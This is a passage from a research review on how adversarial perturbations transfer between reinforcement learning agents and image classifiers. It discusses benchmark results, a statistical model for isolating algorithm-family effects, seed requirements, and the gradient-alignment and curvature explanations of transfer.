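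The results also lack a same-algorithm baseline. Each controller fails in 100 percent of its own adversarial states, but this is true by construction and amounts to a white-box attack. Testing a second PPO controller for the Hopper would have been more informative. If it had failed in 98 percent of the first one's adversarial states, A2C would look as vulnerable to them as another PPO controller. If it had failed in only 13 percent, the gap between A2C and PPO could reflect differences between individual controllers rather than algorithms. The controllers also varied in quality, and Xiong and colleagues describe the HalfCheetah's PPO controller as not well trained.

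Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also studied an attack that works through the environment. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained bystander agents to disrupt other agents in StarCraft II and driving simulations, but left to future work whether a bystander trained against one victim algorithm would succeed against another. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* instead trains the attacker against several algorithms at once.

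### Four versions of Dreamer

*ARB4WM* again tests small changes to what the agent observes. It attacks versions of Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent with a world model, which is a network that predicts how the environment will change. Dreamer compresses each camera image into a short internal description and combines it with a memory of earlier steps. From this combined state, the world model can predict what would follow from different actions. Dreamer trains an actor and a critic on these predicted sequences.

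The benchmark compares the original Dreamer with R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. The four agents differ mainly in how they learn to compress images. Dreamer-InfoNCE, for example, uses a contrastive method, which trains the network to distinguish matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones. All four used R2-Dreamer's training settings, the same training budget and networks of the same size. These shared settings remove some of the differences that complicate the Atari comparison between algorithms.

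The transfer test used one task, Reacher Easy, in which a simulated arm must reach a target. For each source agent, the researchers computed perturbations in several small steps, carrying momentum from one gradient to the next, and applied them to the other three agents. They tested five attack objectives and perturbation sizes up to 0.16. Transfer Drop averages over all these sizes, including zero, so even an attack that reduced a perfect agent's return to zero at every nonzero size would score about 0.94 rather than 1.

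Perturbations computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE gave an average Transfer Drop of about 0.76 to 0.77 across the three victims, compared with about 0.55 to 0.56 for those computed on the original Dreamer. R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro were victims of both sources, so easier victims can't explain the gap of about 0.2.

For these two sources, the choice of victim changed the score by only about 0.01. It mattered much more in Hopper, where attacks using states from TRPO succeeded against one victim 97 percent of the time and against another 23 percent. Perturbations from a more robust source did not transfer better here either. Across the ten benchmark tasks from the same suite, Dreamer-InfoNCE was somewhat more sensitive to random noise than the original Dreamer, but its perturbations transferred better.

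Transfer also depended on the attack's objective. Perturbations transferred best when they lowered the critic's value estimate or made the actor's choice of action more random. They transferred worst when they increased the mismatch between the internal state the world model predicted and the one it inferred from the new image. *ARB4WM* suggests that attacks on value and randomness depend less on the particular source agent. All four agents have an actor and a critic, as do A2C and PPO, so these attacks might also work on agents without a world model. The benchmark's transfer test includes no such agents as victims.

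The test therefore measures transfer within one family only, and can't show whether attacks made using a Dreamer agent work less well against PPO than against another Dreamer. The published matrix also omits white-box results for this task, and the transfer test has no random-noise comparison. Noise could account for part of the damage, since random perturbations produced drops of 0.18 to 0.40 on the same scale across the ten tasks. The results are averaged over 20 evaluation runs, which reduces the influence of lucky episodes but doesn't show how much the scores would change if the agents were retrained.

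### World-action models and imitation learning

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) reported transferred attacks that were nearly as strong as direct ones, but its controllers were not trained by reinforcement learning. They were world-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of robot movements. During training, these models also learn to predict video of what will happen next. The attacks were tested on three variants: the action-only variant outputs movements without predicting video at run time, the joint variant predicts both together, and the IDM variant first predicts the future and then derives the movements from that prediction.

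The variants start from the same pretrained video network and then train on fixed robot datasets, with a loss that penalizes errors in the predicted actions. Li and colleagues describe no reward or trial-and-error learning, so the training is imitation learning.

Their attack also uses no gradients. At each planning step, it tries pairs of opposite changes to the image, measures how far each moves the planned actions from the original plan, and adjusts the perturbation accordingly. To test transfer, they optimized perturbations on one variant and applied them to another on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 trials per task. The table gives the victim's success rate under the basic version of the attack.

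| Source and victim | No attack | Random noise | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-only to joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| IDM to joint | 98.1% | 71.0% | 65.4% | 61.5% |
| Joint to IDM | 98.4% | 75.2% | 70.8% | 66.1% |

Li and colleagues also tested a stealthier version designed to leave the predicted video unchanged. Across all five comparisons, the transferred attack was 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points weaker than the direct one.

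This gap looks small partly because random noise of the same size causes most of the drop in success. On the joint variant, noise alone lowered success by 27 points and the direct attack lowered it by about 37, so optimizing the perturbation added only 9.5 points. The attack computed on the action-only variant kept 6.9 of those points, or 73 percent. An attack computed on the joint variant and applied to the IDM variant kept 48 percent of the direct attack's gain over noise.

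The direct attack was also much weaker than Li and colleagues' gradient attack, which cut success to 49.2 percent for the joint variant and 52.8 percent for the IDM variant. The transferred attacks in the table were about 15 to 18 points weaker than the gradient attack. A gradient attack might find weaknesses specific to one network that the cruder search misses, so its perturbations could lose more of their effect on another variant.

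Li and colleagues conclude that the variants share weaknesses in how they respond to images. A likely reason is that they all started from the same network. *Fast-WAM* (2026), which introduced the action-only design, found that dropping video prediction at run time reduced performance only a little, whereas dropping it from training reduced performance much more. That suggests all three variants depend heavily on features learned from video, whether or not they predict video when acting. Two reinforcement learning agents that start from different random weights lack this shared starting point, so the small gap in *BadWAM* is a poor guide to how well attacks would transfer between A2C and PPO.

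The imitation learners in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* had less in common. They all used ResNet-18 image encoders, but each algorithm trained its encoder together with the rest of its network. On Lift, the easiest task, transferred attacks caused only small drops in success. Despite the shared encoder design, diffusion policy and VQ-BeT generally resisted transferred attacks better than the other algorithms, even on the harder tasks.

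## Is the victim vulnerable because of its family, or fragile to every attack?

Some agents resist attacks from almost any source, and others are vulnerable to nearly all of them. A fragile victim can therefore make attacks seem to transfer better within its family even if family has no effect. To find a real family effect, researchers need at least two sources and two victims, and must check whether each source does unusually well against the victim from its own family. Even then, the effects of shared code or settings can be mistaken for a family effect, and chance differences between training runs can hide or mimic one.

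### Separating the family from the agents

Let T be the return drop when an attack computed on source i hits victim j. A simple model splits it into parts:

$$T_{ij} = \mu + s_i + v_j + \beta F_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall level of damage, s is the strength of the source, and v is the fragility of the victim. F is 1 if the two agents come from the same family and 0 otherwise, and only β measures the effect of sharing a family. The last term, e, is the remaining variation, including luck.

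In the lopsided Hopper results, all the controllers came from one family. States that defeated TRPO also defeated A2C 74 percentage points more often than they defeated PPO, so under the model, A2C is 74 points more fragile than PPO. This difference accounts for most of the 85-point gap between PPO-to-A2C and A2C-to-PPO transfer. Under the model, the other 11 points come from PPO being the stronger source of attacks.

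The following return drops are invented.

| Source agent | Victim: a second DQN | Victim: PPO |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 90% | 40% |
| A2C | 80% | 30% |

The DQN source does far more damage to the other DQN than to PPO, which looks like a family effect. But the A2C source also does 50 points more damage to the DQN victim. To remove such differences, add the two same-family results and subtract the two cross-family ones:

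$$(90 + 30) - (80 + 40) = 0$$

Each sum includes every source once and every victim once, so the sources' strengths and the victims' fragilities cancel, and the contrast equals 2β. Here the contrast is zero. The DQN victim is simply 50 points more fragile than the PPO victim, and the DQN source is 10 points stronger than the A2C source.

If the attack from A2C cut PPO's return by 60 percent instead of 30, the contrast would be (90 + 60) − (80 + 40) = 30, which gives a β of 15 points. The better source would then depend on the victim, because the attack from DQN does more damage to the DQN victim and the attack from A2C does more to PPO.

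This still doesn't establish a family effect, because the two DQNs also share an algorithm. A 30-point increase from the shared algorithm alone would fit the four numbers equally well. Replacing the second DQN with an agent trained with a different value-based algorithm would remove this ambiguity.

In this model, DQN's greater fragility doesn't affect the Atari comparisons, because each one keeps the victim's algorithm fixed. Stronger DQN sources could explain why same-algorithm attacks do better against DQN victims, but source strength can't explain that advantage for all three algorithms, because they can't each have stronger sources than the average of the other two. If the order that Huang and colleagues describe holds for DQN, TRPO and A3C victims, something about the pairing of source and victim must contribute to it.

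### When the contrast misleads

The model treats fragility as adding a fixed amount to the damage, but fragility may multiply the damage instead. Suppose attacks from DQN cause drops of 80 percent in a DQN victim and 40 percent in PPO, and attacks from A2C cause drops of 60 and 30 percent. The DQN victim loses twice as much as PPO under both sources, so neither source is relatively more damaging to its own family. The contrast is still (80 + 30) − (60 + 40) = 10 rather than zero.

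Computing the contrast on the logarithms of the drops would give zero here. The choice of scale matters in real data too, because dividing by each victim's clean score rescales some results more than others. A reversal like the one in the altered example is stronger evidence, because rescaling a victim's results can change the size of the gap between two sources but not which source did more damage.

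The floor on returns, which may have blurred the ℓ1 results on Atari, also distorts the contrast. In the original table, the contrast was zero. Suppose a larger ε would add 40 points to every drop, but no drop can exceed 100 percent. Both attacks on the DQN victim then reach 100 percent, while those on the PPO victim reach 80 and 70 percent. The contrast becomes −10, although nothing about the families has changed. At a still larger ε, every attack reaches the limit, and the contrast is zero whatever the true family effect.

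Researchers also need a control that measures how much damage random noise does. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that even small uniform noise significantly hurt Atari agents, perhaps because game screens never contain noise during ordinary training. Its transfer tests therefore used only victims that had trained with noise. Tekgul and colleagues found that random noise did not significantly reduce their Atari agents' performance. Because these results differ, the control has to use the same agents and perturbation sizes as the attack. It still can't rule out every kind of fragility, since an agent that tolerates noise may be fragile to any perturbation that follows a gradient.

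### What else agents from one family share

The contrast cancels effects specific to a single agent, but not effects of what a pair of agents has in common. If A2C and PPO agents share features besides their way of learning, the added similarity can be mistaken for a family effect.

Agents from different algorithm families may also run on different code. The DQN and PPO agents in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* came from different implementations, and the repository that supplied PPO also contains A2C and ACKTR. A study that took both its on-policy methods from that repository and DQN from elsewhere would not be able to tell whether a difference was due to the family or the software. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) note in *How Many Random Seeds?*, a guide to comparing algorithms, that implementation can matter a great deal even for one algorithm with fixed settings.

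Training settings can matter as much. In *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to defend a simulated computer network. They changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping, one at a time, and trained 20 agents for each version. A single change could alter performance drastically. If A2C and PPO agents use similar learning rates and DQN agents use a different one, the learning rate may explain part of the apparent family effect.

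Similar skill can also be mistaken for a family effect. Agents with similar scores may see similar screens and rely on similar features, so if both on-policy agents play well and both value-based agents play badly, the effects of family and skill can't be separated. Shared experience causes the same problem, as with the two DQNs that Behzadan and Munir trained on one replay buffer. A strong source that hurts every victim more does not, because its strength cancels out in the comparison.

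More training runs do not remove problems like these. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) compared A2C agents with and without memory on a small grid-world task. The agents with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often, and they were ahead on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other. In a follow-up on new maps, the agents with memory succeeded 95 percent of the time. A memory-free network of the same size succeeded 65 percent of the time, but 92 percent when it was given the number of steps that had passed. The original gap was real, but most of it came from access to the step count.

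### Why pairs of agents are not independent

Suppose researchers train five agents with each of four algorithms. The 20 agents form 380 ordered pairs of source and victim, but each agent appears in 38 of them. If one DQN agent happens to be fragile, all 19 attacks on it will do unusual damage. Counting these as 19 separate findings would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Similarly, the six same-algorithm pairings that Huang and colleagues could form from three agents come from only three training runs.

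Testing every source on every victim lets differences in the agents' overall strength and fragility cancel out, but the family bonus may also vary from agent to agent. For example, a DQN agent that has learned an odd way to play Pong may share little with other value-based agents, which would lower the bonus in all its same-family pairs.

Precision therefore depends mainly on the number of trained agents. Reveron-Fonseca treats the training seed, not the test map, as the unit of analysis for the same reason. Researchers can compute a transfer study's margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole agents, together with all their pairs.

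### How many agents to train

A random seed fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of a training run, and results can differ widely between seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah that differed only in their seeds, split into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Colas and colleagues got a similar false positive when they compared DDPG with itself, with five seeds in each group (p = 0.031).

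Small samples also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues estimated that a comparison of two DDPG variants with five seeds each had a 51 percent chance of missing a difference of the size they had observed. With ten seeds each, the chance fell to 19 percent.

The same kind of calculation works for the family contrast. Call one agent from each of four algorithms, two per family, a set. Each set gives one value of the contrast. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true contrast δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent sets is roughly

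$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\, V}{\delta^2},$$

where V is the variance of the contrast between sets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning post-training, warns against using the wrong variance here. It must come from separate training runs, not from different checkpoints of one run or from repeated tests of the same agent.

If the contrast had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), detecting a contrast of 30 points would take six sets, or 24 trained agents. A contrast of 10 points would take 50 sets, or 200 agents. Halving the contrast quadruples the number of agents needed to detect it.

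Other comparisons have also needed many seeds to detect small effects. Reveron-Fonseca needed three paired seeds to detect a gap of 20 points in success rate, 11 for 10 points and 43 for 5. The family contrast combines four results instead of two, so it may well be noisier. Testing each agent three more times reduced the 43 seeds only to 36, because most of the variation came from training. Detecting a 10-point difference took 93 seeds when each agent was scored only on whether it had learned the task. Transfer studies may lose information in the same way if they record only whether each attack succeeded.

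Advice on how many seeds to use varies. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. They judged that 44 of the 66 security papers in their review paid too little attention to variation between runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found little benefit beyond five seeds on most of its eight tasks. But on two tasks, the margin of error was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

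A small pilot can also underestimate the spread. Colas and colleagues show how this could lead researchers to choose seven seeds when they need 17, and advise at least 20 runs in the pilot. For transfer, ten agents per algorithm seems a sensible minimum. With the invented spread above, ten sets could detect a contrast of about 22 points, and 20 sets could detect one of about 16.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

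The on-policy agents could be A2C and PPO, and the value-based agents DQN and the Q-learning method without a replay buffer from the A3C paper. The key contrast would then be

$$(T_{\text{DQN}\to\text{Q}} + T_{\text{A2C}\to\text{PPO}}) - (T_{\text{DQN}\to\text{PPO}} + T_{\text{A2C}\to\text{Q}}),$$

where Q is the second value-based method. No pair in it shares an algorithm, so it measures the family effect alone. The bufferless method has a further advantage. It learns Q-values, like DQN, but from fresh play, like A2C, so its results would help show whether the output or the training data matters more.

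All agents should use the same code base, network layout and screen processing. Researchers could draw the learning rate and other common settings at random from the same ranges for every algorithm, so that agents from the same family do not also tend to have similar settings. To match skill, they could save each agent when it first reaches a preset score, rather than keep only the best few runs, which would make the agents less typical of their algorithm.

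Researchers should first test the attacks on a common set of screens, with equal numbers from each algorithm's play. Otherwise, the screens in the test will depend on the victim's style of play. They could count how often the attacks change the victim's action on screens where source and victim prefer the same move, and then measure the drop in return over whole games.

Both tests need perhaps five values of ε, from one that barely affects any victim to one at which white-box attacks destroy performance. For FGSM, the matching noise control randomly adds or subtracts ε at each pixel, so it changes every pixel by the same amount as the attack but uses no information from a source agent.

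Ten agents per algorithm would give 360 same-algorithm pairs, 400 same-family pairs with different algorithms, and 800 cross-family pairs. If family matters, attacks should do more damage in the same-family pairs than in the cross-family pairs, after allowing for source strength and victim fragility. If only the exact algorithm matters, damage should be similar in those two groups and higher in the same-algorithm pairs.

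A positive result would still apply only to these four algorithms. Four algorithms can be divided into two pairs in three ways, so the grouping by family would produce the largest contrast by chance one time in three. Training more agents per algorithm wouldn't change that. Using eight algorithms, four from each family, would allow 35 groupings and reduce the chance to about 3 percent.

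## Why do attacks transfer between networks with similar gradients?

When two networks have similar input gradients, a change to the input that raises one network's loss tends to raise the other's too. For small perturbations, the rise in the victim's loss depends on the size of its own gradient and on how well that gradient aligns with the source agent's. Tests on classifiers mostly support this explanation. But attacks have also transferred between image networks with almost perpendicular gradients, so alignment helps transfer but isn't necessary for it. In reinforcement learning, alignment can at best predict which actions change, and the return also depends on when they change.

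### The first-order argument

Call the victim's input gradient at some observation $g_v$ and the source agent's $g_s$. Close to that observation, the victim's loss is roughly linear, so a small perturbation η raises it by the sum of changes times slopes:

$$\Delta J_v \approx \eta \cdot g_v.$$

An attacker who can't see $g_v$ has to choose η from $g_s$. If the perturbation may have a Euclidean length of at most ρ, the attacker moves that full distance along the source agent's gradient:

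$$\eta = \rho\,\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2}, \qquad \Delta J_v \approx \rho\,\lVert g_v\rVert_2 \cos\theta.$$

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients, so cos θ is the gradient alignment. A white-box attacker follows $g_v$, for which the cosine is 1, and raises the loss by ρ‖g_v‖₂. The transferred attack therefore raises the loss by cos θ times that amount. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derived this result for classifiers. If the alignment is negative, the attack lowers the victim's loss and makes the victim favor its choice more strongly.

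To first order, the length of the source agent's gradient does not affect how well its attacks transfer, so a source agent can be strong against many victims only if its gradient points in a direction that works against many of them.

For FGSM, which uses only the signs of the source agent's slopes, the share has a different form:

$$\text{share} = \frac{g_v \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\lVert g_v\rVert_1}.$$

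The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the victim's slopes, because white-box FGSM gets every sign right. For example, if an observation has four numbers and the victim's gradient is (3, −2, 1, −1), the denominator is 7.

| Source gradient | Rise in the victim's loss | Share of the white-box effect |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1, −1) | (3 + 2 − 1 + 1)ε = 5ε | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (3 − 2 + 1 − 1)ε = ε | 1/7 = 0.14 |

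The source with gradient (2, −1, −1, −1) has the wrong sign only for the third number, where the victim's slope is small. The other source has the wrong sign for two numbers, which cancels most of the effect of the numbers it gets right. Its attack would need seven times the ε of a white-box attack to have the same effect, while the better source's attack would need 1.4 times. Under an ℓ2 limit, the share of the white-box effect that each attack achieves is the cosine between its source's gradient and the victim's, which is 0.78 for the better source and 0.13 for the other.

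Unlike the cosine, the FGSM share can change when the agents swap roles. If the agent with gradient (2, −1, −1, −1) is the victim and the one with gradient (3, −2, 1, −1) is the source, the share is 3/5, or 0.60.

A poorly aligned source can do more damage than a well-aligned one if its victim has a larger gradient. Against a victim with the gradient (30, −20, 10, −10), the source (1, 1, 1, 1) raises the loss by 10ε. That is twice the increase from the better-aligned source against the original victim, although the share is still only 0.14. Because the damage is the product of the victim's fragility and the source's alignment, comparing raw return drops can suggest a family effect that doesn't exist.

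Each agent's loss uses the agent's own preferred action as the label. Suppose a game has two actions, and two agents score them almost identically. If one slightly prefers "up" and the other slightly prefers "down", their input gradients point in nearly opposite directions, and an attack computed on one agent strengthens the other's existing choice. The average gradient alignment over all observations therefore also depends on how often the agents prefer the same action.

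### Gradient size and unstable sources

Demontis and colleagues tested the argument on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained source and victim classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several learning algorithms, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Across source-victim pairs, alignment correlated significantly with the error a transferred attack caused relative to a white-box attack. The main findings also held for ℓ1 attacks on Android malware detectors.

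They trained each algorithm with weak and with strong regularization, a penalty that discourages complicated functions. The strongly regularized versions had smaller input gradients and withstood white-box attacks better. Across algorithms, however, gradient size did not predict vulnerability. The weakly regularized logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

The same difficulty arises when comparing a DQN agent with a PPO agent. The size of a DQN's gradient depends on the units of its rewards, because the attack treats differences in points as log-odds. A PPO agent's gradient shrinks when the agent is confident. If the agent gives its preferred action a probability of 0.999, the other actions together have a weight of 0.001 in the gradient, compared with 0.5 when the preferred action has a probability of 0.5. A small gradient at the clean observation is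 therefore weak evidence that an agent is robust, since a confident agent's scores might be just as easy to reverse.

The source matters in a way that a single cosine misses. Demontis and colleagues measured how much a source classifier's loss at the attacked image varied when they retrained it on fresh data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[J^2] - \mathbb{E}[J]^2.$$

Source classifiers with less variation generally produced attacks that transferred better. Most were strongly regularized, and their attacks remained effective even when the classifiers were trained on a fifth of the data. If a network's loss has many small bumps, an attack can end up on a bump that another network doesn't have. Reinforcement learning agents may vary more than these classifiers because each training run also collects its own data.

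Later work supports this. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on image classifiers trained to resist perturbations transferred more broadly than attacks made on ordinary ones. Some pairs of closely related networks, such as two sizes of DenseNet, showed strong transfer even with ordinary training. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds the attacker's expected error over a whole population of possible victims. The bound combines the error on the source networks with a gap between sources and victims, which widens when the two populations differ. For agents, the natural population is every agent that one algorithm could produce from different seeds, so two A2C agents would come from the same population, but an A2C agent and a PPO agent would not. The bound would help show whether attacks transfer better within an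 algorithm family only if someone measured the gap between the A2C and PPO populations.

### Almost perpendicular gradients that still transferred

The strongest evidence against the first-order argument comes from *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which studied five networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three sizes of ResNet. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, yet attacks that aimed to cause any error, rather than a specific one, transferred well.

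The attack in the table below takes one step along the source's gradient and changes colour values by about 23.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Perturbation of about the same size | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 67–86% |
| Transferred attack | 7–25% |
| White-box attack | 1–5% |

Under the first-order argument, an alignment of 0.02 makes this transferred attack equivalent to a white-box attack with an average change of about 0.5, which seems too small to cause so much damage. Results with much smaller perturbations fit the argument more closely. Attacks from a stronger, many-step method, with an average change of 1.2 to 1.6, fooled the network they were made on every time, but the other networks still classified 84 to 100 percent of images correctly.

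The larger perturbation ends far from the original image, where the gradients at the starting point may no longer apply. Liu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of five networks around one photograph, in a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. A decision boundary is the line at which a network stops giving the correct label, and the five boundaries nearly coincided. VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region where it gave a wrong label. A small perturbation could land in that hole and mislead only VGG-16, while a large one would cross the boundaries of all five networks.

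*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured the distances from images of handwritten digits to networks' decision boundaries. In the direction of the attack, the source network's boundary was an average of 1.64 from the image, and another network's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. An attack of length 5 crosses both, so it can transfer without closely following the victim's gradient, provided that the victim's boundary lies on its path.

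Networks can all be easy to fool without having boundaries this close. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60 percent of the time. They then added a pattern to two central pixels of each image. The pattern identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic classifier could use it. Both classifiers remained vulnerable, but attacks no longer transferred between them.

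### Curvature

Curvature is the rate at which the slopes themselves change. For a smooth loss, the next term in the approximation includes it:

$$\Delta J_v \approx \eta \cdot g_v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H_v\,\eta,$$

where $H_v$ contains the second derivatives of the victim's loss. Doubling the perturbation doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim's gradient has length 1, the alignment is 0.02 and the curvature along the attack is 0.1. A perturbation of length 0.1 gains 0.002 from the gradient and 0.0005 from curvature. At length 10, it gains 0.2 from the gradient and 5 from curvature. Two networks with perpendicular gradients could therefore share a large attack if their losses bend upwards in the same directions.

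Curvature does not always matter this much. In one digit-recognition network, Tramèr and colleagues found second derivatives so small that the best perturbation still pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient.

*TRS* (2021) combined alignment and curvature in two bounds on the probability of transfer. They apply to targeted attacks, which succeed only if both networks give the wrong label that the attacker chose. The paper calls a network β-smooth if moving the input by a distance r changes its gradient by at most βr. In simplified form, the lower bound is

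$$P(\text{transfer}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest alignment over all inputs and labels. Greater alignment raises this minimum. A larger β, which allows more curvature, lowers C and raises k, so that the bound guarantees less.

For small enough ε, the upper bound is

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_v}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1 + S_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

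The numerator adds the two networks' average losses on clean inputs. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest initial loss of either network for the attacker's label, B limits the length of their gradients, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest alignment. Larger gradients, closer alignment and more curvature all shrink the denominator, which allows more transfer. Because the bounds use the extreme alignments over every possible input, they are better at showing whether each factor raises or lowers transfer than at predicting the transfer rate for two particular agents.

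The square root in the upper bound is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, a perturbation halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it can do 71 percent of the white-box damage to both networks. An attacker with access to only one of the gradients would have difficulty finding this perturbation.

In an experiment in the same paper, a group of classifiers was trained on small colour photographs with a penalty for similar gradients but none for curvature. Against FGSM with ε = 0.02, the group classified 56 percent of images correctly, compared with 44 percent for a group trained with both penalties. Against 50-step attacks with half that ε, it got none right, while the group with both penalties got about half right. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, which the training had controlled, whereas the 50-step attack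 recomputes the gradient as it changes the image. Both attacks targeted the whole group, so the results measure transfer between its members only indirectly. But GAL, another method that penalized similar gradients, also failed to make transfer between members rare.

### Many small components

Even a cosine of 0.02 between the source's and victim's gradients has some effect when the input has thousands of numbers. An Atari observation has 28,224, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size is typically about 1/√28,224, or 0.006. A cosine of 0.02 is more than three times that, and the resulting perturbation pushes consistently in the harmful direction, whereas random noise helps the victim as often as it hurts. With FGSM, the source achieves 2 percent of the first-order effect of using the victim's own gradient if it gets the right sign on inputs that make up 51 percent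 of the victim's total absolute gradient.

A victim also has many directions in which it is slightly vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues proved that if each perturbation must achieve at least a share α of the first-order white-box effect, an attacker can find up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular perturbations (100 for α = 0.1), as long as the input has that many dimensions. With two fully connected networks that classify digits, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled the source, and 25 of these also fooled the victim. With two convolutional networks, the type that Atari agents use, they found 15, and only two transferred. Random mixtures of the source's perturbations still fooled the convolutional victim 63 percent of the time.

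The gradient cosines in Liu and colleagues' study were tiny, but they still gave some indication of which source network to choose. GoogLeNet's gradients were the least aligned with those of all three ResNets, and its one-step attack was the weakest, or tied for the weakest, against each of them. VGG-16's gradients were the most aligned with GoogLeNet's, and VGG-16 was the best source of attacks against it. The test used only 100 images, so several of these gaps could be due to chance. Transfer between the ResNets was not reliably better than transfer to them from VGG-16, so it isn't safe to assume that related networks share more attacks.

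A single cosine can also hide strong agreement on a few pixels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticizes the cosine over the full gradient for counting every pixel, even though robust image classifiers effectively ignore many of them. The same could happen in Pong, where most of the screen is background. Suppose two agents agree exactly on 100 important pixels with slopes of size 1, while the other 28,124 pixels have slopes of size 0.05 with unrelated signs. The gradient alignment is then about 0.59, but the FGSM share is only about 0.07, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount and most pixels are background. An ℓ1 attack that changes only the 28 steepest pixels would achieve the full white-box effect.

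These invented numbers illustrate another possible reason why ℓ1 attacks in Huang and colleagues' experiments worked almost as well across algorithms as white-box attacks did. The three kinds of attack may use different parts of the gradient, and agents' gradients may match where they are steepest but differ elsewhere. Researchers could check this by computing the share separately for each norm.

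Liu and colleagues' use of much larger perturbations also limits what their results imply for Atari. Their average change of 23.5 is about 9 percent of the brightness range, roughly 90 times the ε = 0.001 at which Huang and colleagues often halved the victim's return. The first-order argument should hold better for changes as small as Huang and colleagues', but the gradient alignment of ImageNet classifiers doesn't show how closely the gradients of Atari agents align.

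### What newer work confirms and corrects

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that if two networks compute the same function, any attack on the input does the same harm to both, even if their internal representations differ. Their input gradients are also identical everywhere. Making the same moves in ordinary play is a much weaker condition, because two agents that do so may still score the moves differently and respond differently to screens that never occur in the game.

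Researchers still disagree about how to measure similarity between networks that are not identical. *DRIFT* (2025), a theory and defence for image classifiers, uses the squared cosine between the networks' gradients, together with a smoothness assumption, to measure shared vulnerability. Squaring gives cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 the same score, but to first order an attack raises the victim's loss in the first case and lowers it in the second. The signed cosine is therefore the better predictor of whether an attack transfers.

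*FlyHack* (2026) provides an unusually direct test of the link between gradient similarity and transfer, using 50 versions of a model of the fly's visual system and six convolutional networks. With a fixed limit on the perturbation, attacks transferred between versions of the fly model 61 percent of the time, with a mean alignment of 0.14. Attacks transferred between convolutional networks that differed only in their random seed 50 percent of the time, although the mean alignment was −0.08.

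The order of the two groups fits the first-order argument, but the size of the gap does not. A slightly negative alignment should make transferred attacks useless on average, unless curvature or large perturbations account for most of the effect. Random noise might also cause some of the 50 percent. When each perturbation was only as large as needed to fool its own source, the order reversed, with 15 percent for the fly models and 29 percent for the convolutional networks. That comparison is confounded because sources that are easier to fool then produce smaller perturbations. Grouping the models by transfer or by gradient similarity also did not separate the two families.

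Broader measures of similarity have not predicted transfer any better. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a possible correlation for some image networks, such as AlexNet and the VGG models, but similarity did not consistently predict any attack's success across all the networks. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared backbone (the main part of the network) mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients, but its result fits the pixel example, in which two agents share nearly everything under one attack and little under another.

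These studies do not explain why some networks' gradients align. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) attribute both vulnerability and transfer to interference between features, which occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They found that networks trained on similar data develop similar interference.

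### From changed actions to lost reward

A classifier's mistake on one image has no effect on the next image. An agent's mistake can cost anything from nothing to the whole game, and it changes what the agent sees afterwards. If V and Q describe the victim's normal play, the expected loss of discounted return is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big)\right],$$

where the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ come from play under attack. Each term is the cost of one action, which is its advantage with the sign reversed.

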